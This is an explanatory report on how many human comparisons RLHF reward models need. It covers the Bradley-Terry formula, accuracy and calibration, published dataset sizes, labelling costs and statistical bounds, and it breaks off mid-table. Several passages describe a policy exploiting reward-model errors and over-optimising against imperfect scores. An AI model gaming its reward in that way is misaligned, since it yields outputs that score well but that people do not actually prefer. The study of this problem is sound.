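# How Many Human Comparisons Reliable Preference Learning Needs

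## Comparisons, reward models and what counts as reliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as making a reply tactful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach simulated robots and players of Atari games, asking people to choose between pairs of short video clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, and the paper's procedure became the standard one for language models.

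People's judgements are slow and expensive to collect, but a system that learns from too few of them will mispredict what people want. The number a developer needs depends on the task, the people judging, and what the developer means by "reliable", a word researchers use in several senses.

### From one choice to a trained model

A comparison, or label, is one judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second response, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the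 choice. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the preferred response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Developers use such rows to train a reward model. They usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which picks the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The new model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score.

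A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to people's choices. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

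Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the dataset. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −ln P(preferred response beats rejected response)

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen Ramaphosa answer 1.0 and the Zuma answer 0.0. It then gives the choice a 73% probability, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. The correction is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is larger for more surprising choices and nearly three times as large with the swapped scores. The same network produces every score, so the correction also changes the scores of responses that nobody has compared. Otherwise, no affordable number of labels could cover the responses a language model might write.

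The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of answers their annotators had written. As the gap between two scores widens, the predicted chance that a person picks the lower-scored option approaches zero, but people make mistakes at any gap. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

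The developer then trains the policy, the language model that will write the responses. In the InstructGPT work, the policy responded to random customer prompts and the reward model scored each response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then made high-scoring responses more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The training objective penalised drifting away from the starting model, to guard against the policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and repeat the cycle. A well-known alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

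### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Two scores out of ten can convey more than which response won, but *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, in experiments on a variety of tasks, scores were often significantly noisier per judgement than comparisons. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough.

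Scores can also be harder for the learning algorithm to use than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on exact numerical scores from the simulator, which contained no human error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm relying on comparisons alone can systematically find the model that people would like best. If one model corrects a factual error on one prompt and another improves the style on a different prompt, each wins one comparison, and the labels don't show that the error mattered more. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of how good responses were, using questions about what people would pay, and found that training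 on these judgements and comparisons together beat training on comparisons alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which can be cheaper and easier to give, with comparisons, which are far better for ordering the close contenders at the top.

Some developers record how strong a preference is and then discard that information. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each answer to a binary label before training the reward model.

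### What the size of a dataset counts

To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. They report 33,000 prompts in their reward-model training set, which at one ranking per prompt is roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Comparing the 33,000 with another paper's count of pairs would therefore understate the size of their dataset by a factor of at least six.

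Pairs from one ranking carry less information than the same number of separate judgements. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows without another judgement. Nine responses form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent choices. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the training data. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

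A large number of comparisons can also come from very few prompts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons from only 1,000 prompts. Long conversations complicate the count further because developers often make each turn a separate training prompt. The work required for each label also varies greatly. In the 2017 experiments, clips lasted one or two seconds and contractors judged each pair in three to five seconds, which is much less work than reading two long answers and checking their facts.

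### What "reliable" can mean

A reward model's raw scores have no absolute meaning, so inspecting them does not show how good the model is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour.

Held-out accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain. The developer keeps some comparisons out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator picked. Random guessing would score 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the held-out group. A score near 100% was not possible, because the annotators agreed with one another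 only about 73% of the time. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the reward model scores only the current policy's responses during RLHF, so accuracy on other models' responses can mislead.

Outside benchmarks test whether what a reward model has learned carries over to prompts from other sources. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must give its top score to the one right response among four, so guessing scores 25%. These results can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, because a model that orders 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would pick the best of four only 51% of the time. Scores were about 20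 points lower on average than on the older RewardBench. The best model averaged 84% but scored only 66% on following precise instructions.

Calibration concerns the predicted percentages as well as the order of the responses. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Likewise, people should prefer the higher-scoring response in 73% of the pairs with a score gap of 1.0. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies across the groups. Accuracy does not measure calibration, since multiplying every score by ten keeps the order and therefore the accuracy the same, but turns the 73% into 99.995%. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but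 imperfectly with their accuracy on RewardBench 2, and that the correlation is weakest in mathematics and precise instructions. *RewardUQ* (2026) extends the check to the upper and lower bounds that some reward models put on each probability. Calibration matters most when a developer relies on the model's own uncertainty, for instance to decide which pairs to send to annotators next.

All these measures use a fixed set of responses. When developers use a reward model, they search for responses it scores highly, and the search also finds responses it scores highly by mistake. In best-of-N, the simplest search, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. PPO changes the policy itself to raise the scores of its responses.

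Researchers use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either procedure moves the policy from the starting model. For each response from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and it is zero when the two models are identical. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N−1)/N, or 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

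Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how searching for high reward-model scores affects true quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As the search pushed harder towards a small model's scores, the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. Random error explains part of this. If each score is true quality plus random error, the highest of many scores probably includes a lucky error, and where error varies as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is illusory. But with well-behaved noise, true quality would still rise, only more slowly, so Gao and colleagues infer that the fall requires some other kind of error. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence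 than best-of-N, so KL figures are comparable only within one method.

The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends on how intensively they will search for high-scoring responses. Best-of-4 requires scores that sort ordinary responses, while best-of-1,000 requires scores that stay reliable among the top thousandth of responses, which few comparisons cover. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the KL divergence that a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

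Accuracy predicts these later results unevenly. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance with best-of-16. The link was weak with PPO, which they ran with 17 reward models. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences that differ from person to person, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO, the highest among three benchmarks.

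In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. This is because a reward model can rank every response correctly yet give almost equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to write, which leaves PPO with little gradient to follow. Extra labels that raise accuracy may therefore do little for the policy.

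The policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer its response to a fixed baseline's, is the measure closest to what users experience. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt only 71% of the time, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. It also depends on the starting model and the training settings. Still, InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted more than a quarter of individual choices, and people clearly preferred its policy anyway. A developer who only wants a policy that people clearly prefer needs fewer labels than one who plans to optimize heavily against the reward model's scores.

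No single kind of study covers all these measures. Results from real systems link a label count to a win rate, but they seldom show how many labels would have been too few. Statistical theory gives the rate at which errors in the scores or the policy shrink as labels accumulate, usually assuming that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Learning curves, which track held-out accuracy as a training set grows, use real human labels but involve no search. Experiments with a gold reward model can track true quality throughout best-of-N or PPO, but their judge is not human.

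Studies of annotators measure how often people agree, which limits held-out accuracy. Comparisons of datasets mostly rely on outside benchmarks, and they can separate label quality from quantity only when the datasets are otherwise similar. In tests of active selection, an algorithm chooses which pairs people judge, and researchers measure how many labels this saves at equal accuracy or win rate. Trials of AI labels use a language model as the judge and measure how close a policy trained without human comparisons can come to one trained with them.

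## What developers have collected and paid for

Published counts of human comparisons range from a few hundred to more than a million. The smallest counts come from the earliest work, on narrow tasks that people could judge quickly. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. Eight standard robot tasks took 700 comparisons each, and the robots then did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 each, with mixed results. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

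Language tasks took tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries from their smaller policy to those the posts' authors had written. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. They collected 21,548 comparisons, trained on about 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whose rankings yielded at least roughly 200,000 pairs.

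Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered about 162,000 comparisons in three stages for an early Anthropic assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first 86,000 covered responses from the starting model. In nearly half of these, workers were trying to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Another 54,000 covered responses that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16. The last 22,000 covered responses from policies that Anthropic retrained roughly every week for five weeks. A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, so the dataset came from some 40,000 conversations.

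Meta collected far more for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons from Meta's own annotators, collected in weekly batches. Meta added about 1.5 million pairs from public datasets, over a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives no total for the next generation, but reports that 82% of the comparisons were in general English, 7% concerned code, 6% reasoning and tools, and 5% other languages.

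Disclosure has not improved since. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent human datasets released for models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on one of Nvidia's models, lists 82,000 pairs for its reward model, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3. Nvidia made some of the remaining pairs by having a stronger model write a bad response and pairing it with a good response from a weaker model.

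Developers also reuse labels. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on the 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3, some of the 140,000 user votes in a public dataset, and synthetic safety data, so it used at most 180,000 human judgements. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. The HelpSteer3 comparisons have been used for at least three models, and a developer who downloads them can train a reward model without hiring annotators.

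Some developers no longer use human comparisons in preference training. The Allen Institute for AI used 260,000 pairs for the preference training of its open model Olmo 3, and the breakdown in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists only pairs that models produced or judged.

| Year | System or dataset | Task | Count | Unit | Source |
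|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robot | Backflip | 900 | Pairs of video clips | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2017 | Simulated robots | Eight standard tasks | 700 per task | Pairs of video clips | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2017 | Atari players | Seven games | 5,500 per game | Pairs of video clips | Christiano and colleagues |
| 2020 | GPT-3-style models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | Pairs of summaries | Stiennon and colleagues |
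| 2021 | WebGPT | Long answers with references | 21,548 | Pairs of answers, about 16,000 for training | Nakano and colleagues |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Customers' instructions | About 33,000 | Prompts, with 4 to 9 responses ranked for each | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Helpful and harmless dialogue | About 162,000 | Pairs of responses, about four per conversation | Bai and colleagues |
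| 2023 | Llama 2 | Helpful and safe dialogue | 1,418,091 | Pairs from Meta's annotators | *Llama 2* |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | Dialogue, code, reasoning, languages | No total | Percentages by domain | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 | General assistance | 10,000 | Human-judged pairs | *Nemotron-Cascade* |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3 | General, science, code, languages | 40,000 | Human-judged pairs | *Nemotron-Cascade* |
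| 2025 | Nemotron-Cascade | General assistance | 82,000 | Human-judged and generated pairs | *Nemotron-Cascade* |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 | General assistance | 260,000 | Pairs without human judges | *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* |

Second-hand counts can differ greatly from the original figures. *Llama 2* lists 176,625 comparisons for the summarisation dataset, compared with 64,832 in the original paper, and 13,333 for WebGPT, compared with 21,548 in the original. Differences in how people treat ties and evaluation data may explain such gaps.

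### Why these counts are not requirements

A successful project shows that its labels were enough for its own result, with its own starting model. It doesn't show whether half as many would have been enough, because developers rarely retrain the whole system on fewer labels. But Christiano and colleagues repeated their robot tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from a simulated judge, and with 1,400 the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising when they were trained on all 1.4 million of its labels.

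People preferred WebGPT's best answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, after about 16,000 training comparisons. They preferred Anthropic's assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, after ten times as many. These results don't show how much the extra comparisons helped, because the tasks, models and human writers all differed, and WebGPT chose each answer from 64 attempts. Bai and colleagues, who reported the Anthropic result, also warn that it may not represent performance on real-world tasks.

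Some totals are large partly because developers collect new comparisons as the policy improves. The policy's responses become unlike those in the older comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons on its latest models before each new version of Llama 2. For Llama 3, it went through six rounds, training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but using only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. The total over six rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many labels one round needed.

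A final training set can also contain fewer comparisons than the developer paid for. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs in which the preferred response was only "slightly" or "marginally" better. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. A team buying human comparisons for the first time may also see little improvement on its benchmarks. Teams seldom publish papers about such projects, so the published record overrepresents purchases that worked.

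Even a single model may not have one right number of comparisons. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance peaked at different amounts of preference data for different kinds of task. In each pair, the response from a larger model was assumed to be better than the response from a much smaller one, so the peaks might fall elsewhere with human labels. But a developer choosing one dataset size for a general assistant would probably still have to trade performance on some tasks for performance on others.

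A label count also doesn't show how many people provided the labels. Five contractors provided about half of WebGPT's data, and at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, reports around 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A reward model trained on 160,000 choices by a few dozen workers may predict those workers' choices well but other people's poorly.

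### Minutes and dollars per comparison

The time each comparison takes has varied far more than hourly pay is likely to vary. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements of video clips took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that cost about $36, or less than one cent per judgement. The computing for the same training run cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

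Comparisons that require reading take longer. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes for each pair of summaries, though no summary was longer than a couple of sentences. Part of the time went to quality control. Workers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post, and 10–20% of their questions came from a shared pool that the researchers used to check agreement.

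WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, roughly 150 times as long as comparing a pair of clips. A contractor following the full procedure read two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. Most of these steps were optional in nine tasks out of ten, and only the final verdict was used for training. Nakano and colleagues did not ask contractors to research the facts independently, which would have taken even longer. Even so, the contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree.

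WebGPT's figures are complete enough to work out a budget:

- **Comparisons:** 21,548 comparisons at 10 minutes each come to about 3,590 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, this costs about $90,000.
- **Cost per training label:** Only 16,000 of the comparisons went into training, so each of those effectively cost $5.60, although ten minutes of work costs only $4.17.
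- **Demonstrations:** The project also needed 6,209 examples of people answering questions with the browser, at about 15 minutes each. These add 1,550 hours and $39,000, for a total of about $129,000.

The total leaves out the labelling company's fee, the paid trials for new contractors and the researchers' own time. It depends equally on the hourly wage and the time each comparison takes. If the questions had required doctors or senior programmers at an assumed $100 an hour, the comparisons alone would have cost about $360,000, or $22 for each one used in training. At two minutes per comparison and $25 an hour, the same 21,548 labels would cost $18,000.

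Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data company, worth about $500,000 and delivered over six weeks. If all of that went on wages at $25 an hour, it would buy 20,000 hours, enough for 120,000 ten-minute comparisons or 600,000 two-minute ones. The company's margin reduces both numbers. Buyers must often reserve mathematics and code annotators weeks ahead. When the labels should cover the newest model's responses, a delay on either side can leave a developer paying for judgements of a model it has already replaced.

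Developers also pay annotators for work other than judging responses. Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts, and Llama 3's could also edit the preferred response to improve it. The amount of reading grew too, from an average of about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per example in Llama 2's data to about 1,040 in Llama 3's.

Developers don't pay wages for votes from the public, but they can't control how fast the votes arrive. Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024. At that rate, matching Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would take two to four years. Users also choose the prompts, so a developer who needs comparisons on a rare language or a dangerous request may get very few. The votes have nevertheless become valuable. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, reached annualised revenue of about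 $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell model comparisons to businesses.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, developers no longer need anyone to compare responses. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the policy attempts problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a set of tests on code. A correct attempt typically receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The check replaces the reward model, so this stage uses no comparisons. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, go through this stage after preference training.

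Programs can also produce comparisons for free. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem make a preference pair. In another example, from Lambert, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A few lines of code confirm which response obeys the instruction, and the developer marks that one as preferred. Lambert notes that in narrow areas like these, such pairs can work better than pairs judged on overall quality.

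Meta's experience with code shows the limits of automatic checking. To make training examples for Llama 3, Meta had the model write solutions to programming problems, then checked them with tools that catch syntax errors and tests the model had also written. The model could revise solutions that failed, and about 20% of all solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. This worked on problems that Meta had generated for the purpose.

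Responses to ordinary prompts were harder to check because they mixed code with explanation, and some users wanted only an outline or a small edit that could not be run. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade these responses and kept only those with perfect marks. Benchmark scores then fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the difficult prompts, so Meta revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. It also continued to buy human comparisons of code.

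Most of what people asked of early assistants had no answer that a program could check. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's reward model, 76% asked for open-ended writing, brainstorming, chat, rewriting or summarising. Another 8% asked for classification, information extraction or answers to questions about a supplied text, which a program could often check against a stored answer. Open questions made up 12%, some with short factual answers and others needing a long explanation like WebGPT's. Programming was not a separate category, and developers now use language models for it widely, so the checkable share is probably larger today.

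People still have to judge tone, clarity, writing quality, whether a long explanation is sound, and whether a refusal is reasonable. Nvidia's recent models therefore keep an RLHF stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained partly on human comparisons evaluates every pair.

For checkable tasks, people still have to supply problems hard enough to teach the model something, along with correct answers or tests. Lambert says that, besides comparisons, human data work now focuses mainly on writing prompts and on difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. One good problem can yield thousands of automatically graded attempts, whereas a human comparison covers a single pair of responses.

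## What statistical theory says about the number needed

The simplest case in statistical theory is a vote on two fixed responses. Suppose a developer asks n people, chosen at random, which of the two they prefer. Each person votes for the more popular response with probability 1/2 + e, so e is 0.1 for a 60% preference. The majority gets it wrong only if that response's share of the votes falls at least e below its expected value. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often an average of independent votes strays so far:

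P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence gives n = ln 20 / (2e²), or about 1.5/e². This formula guarantees that confidence in every case, but an exact calculation gives less than half as many votes.

| Preference for the more popular response | Votes by the formula | Votes by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 | 9 |
| 60% | 150 | 67 |
| 55% | 600 | About 270 |
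| 51% | 15,000 | About 6,800 |

Halving the distance between the true preference rate and 50% quadruples the number of votes needed to detect the preference, because the random error in a vote share shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of votes. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, 600 votes on one pair of answers would take 100 hours.

Most pairs are probably clearer than that. If every pair were equally clear, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would mean that 84% of annotators prefer the same response in each pair, and by the formula, 13 votes per pair would be enough. Real datasets mix obvious pairs with near ties, and annotators who click at random push every preference towards 50%. The votes must also be independent, so asking one person 13 times is not enough.

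But a wrong verdict on a close call does little harm. If the harm equals the margin e, the expected harm after n votes is at most about 0.3/√n for any e. With 150 votes, that is 2.5 percentage points. Much of the theory of reward models therefore bounds how much quality a policy loses through wrong verdicts, as well as how many there are.

### Sharing information across pairs

Developers usually buy a single label for most pairs, which is far too few to establish which response in a given pair people prefer. A reward model can still learn from such data because the pairs share features. Suppose that citing a source adds 0.4 to a response's score, so that people choose the response with a source 60% of the time if the two are otherwise equal. A developer who collects 150 votes on one such pair learns which of those two responses is better, but collecting one vote on each of 150 such pairs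 shows that sources help, which the developer can apply to responses that nobody has compared.

Without shared features, a ranking method has to estimate a separate score for every item. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work on this problem, where the number of comparisons needed often grows as N log N for N items. A language model can write too many different responses for this approach to cover them all.

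The simplest model with shared features is linear. It scores each response to a prompt as a weighted sum of d numerical features, and only the weights have to be learned. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The features usually come from the last layer of a language model, so d is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

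Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the weights that fit the labels best. If the comparisons vary along every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

error ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The error here is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and true score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. C is a constant that the proof does not specify, and γ depends on how lopsided the preferences can be.

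As before, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many. Doubling the number of features doubles the labels, so GPT-3's features would require three times as many labels as LLaMA 7B's. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% requires almost no extra labels, because it adds only about 4 to a sum that already exceeds 4,096.

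The factor γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response in the most lopsided pair the model allows. Raising the largest allowed score gap from 2 to 4 raises p from 88% to 98% and lowers γ from 0.105 to 0.018, which increases the number of labels in the bound 35-fold. Lopsided pairs provide little information about the exact size of a gap, because nearly everyone picks the same response whether the gap is 4 or 6. A developer who only wants to rank responses correctly doesn't need the exact size, so the bound can greatly overstate how many labels that developer needs.

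Zhu and colleagues also find that, when the dataset is large, fitting each ranking as a whole gives more precise weights than splitting it into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues do. In simulations with three features, the advantage was greater for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

### Coverage and pessimism

The bound on the error in the weights applies only to the kinds of pairs in the dataset, and a trained policy may write quite different responses. To bound the quality a policy loses, Zhu and colleagues multiply this error by a coverage factor. The factor is large if the best responses stand out for features that rarely differed between the compared responses. Doubling the factor quadruples the number of labels needed. If such a feature never differed between the compared responses, no number of labels is enough.

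Poor coverage can lead to a bad policy even when the reward model fits its data well. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four responses and two features that affect the true score. The first feature lowers the score by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Has first feature | Has second feature | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
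| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

People compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and responses 2 and 3 in the remaining one. Response 3 is better than response 2 by a full point, but a person picks response 2 with 27% probability. If that happens, the only label about the first feature is wrong, and the reward model scores a harmful feature as beneficial. A policy that takes the top-scoring response will then usually choose response 1 instead of response 4 and lose a full point. Additional labels collected the same way all go to responses 1 and 2, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

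A pessimistic policy avoids this by giving each response the lowest score reasonably consistent with the labels. The score of response 1 drops sharply because it depends on the first feature, and only one label gives information about that feature. The score of response 4 hardly changes because it depends only on the second feature, which all the other labels give information about. The policy's loss therefore shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the contrast in simulations with 10 to 500 labels. They also proved that, for a given coverage factor, no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

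Pessimism ensures that the policy does nearly as well as the best alternative that the comparisons cover well, but it doesn't supply missing information. The calculation is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose. The substitute is rough because the penalty depends on the distance from the starting model, not on how uncertain the reward estimates are. The other remedy is to collect more labels on poorly covered pairs, which active selection tries to do automatically.

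### When people do not choose as the formula predicts

These bounds assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula can represent a set of preferences if and only if the same preferences could arise from drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt. Developers can meet this condition by generating good and bad responses separately. If they make the good response by editing the bad one, the two are not independent and the formula may not fit.

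The formula also fails when preferences run in a circle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce these percentages. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the scores whose predicted percentages come closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the dataset. If people compare the three pairs equally often, A, B and C all get the same score. If they compare A with B far more often than the other pairs, A scores above B. The choice of pairs therefore affects the scores even with unlimited labels.

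Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the formula was correct, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they had deliberately made it incorrect. More comparisons brought the scores closer to the best available fit in both cases, but could not remove the error caused by the formula.

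### Margin and connectivity

A reward model ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap between their scores is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. When margins are larger, the model can make larger errors and still rank the responses correctly, so training requires fewer labels.

How fast the mistakes shrink depends on what they call connectivity. If the members of two chess clubs never play each other, no number of games within the clubs will show which club is stronger. Similarly, two reward models may agree on every pair that people compared but disagree on the responses that matter in use (the test responses). Connectivity is the smallest value, across any two candidate models, of their disagreement on the compared pairs divided by their disagreement on the test responses. It extends Zhu and colleagues' concept of coverage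 to nonlinear models.

The resulting guarantee holds for any margin k:

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin above k − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

D is another unspecified constant. Complexity measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise, and it typically shrinks as 1/√n. Under this bound, halving k takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many in the simple vote. The bound is probably loose, since it has to hold for any type of reward model.

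To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They kept a language model's features fixed and learned only the weights on those features. They tested all four models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and used a strong reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (in ten-thousandths) | Accuracy |
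|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
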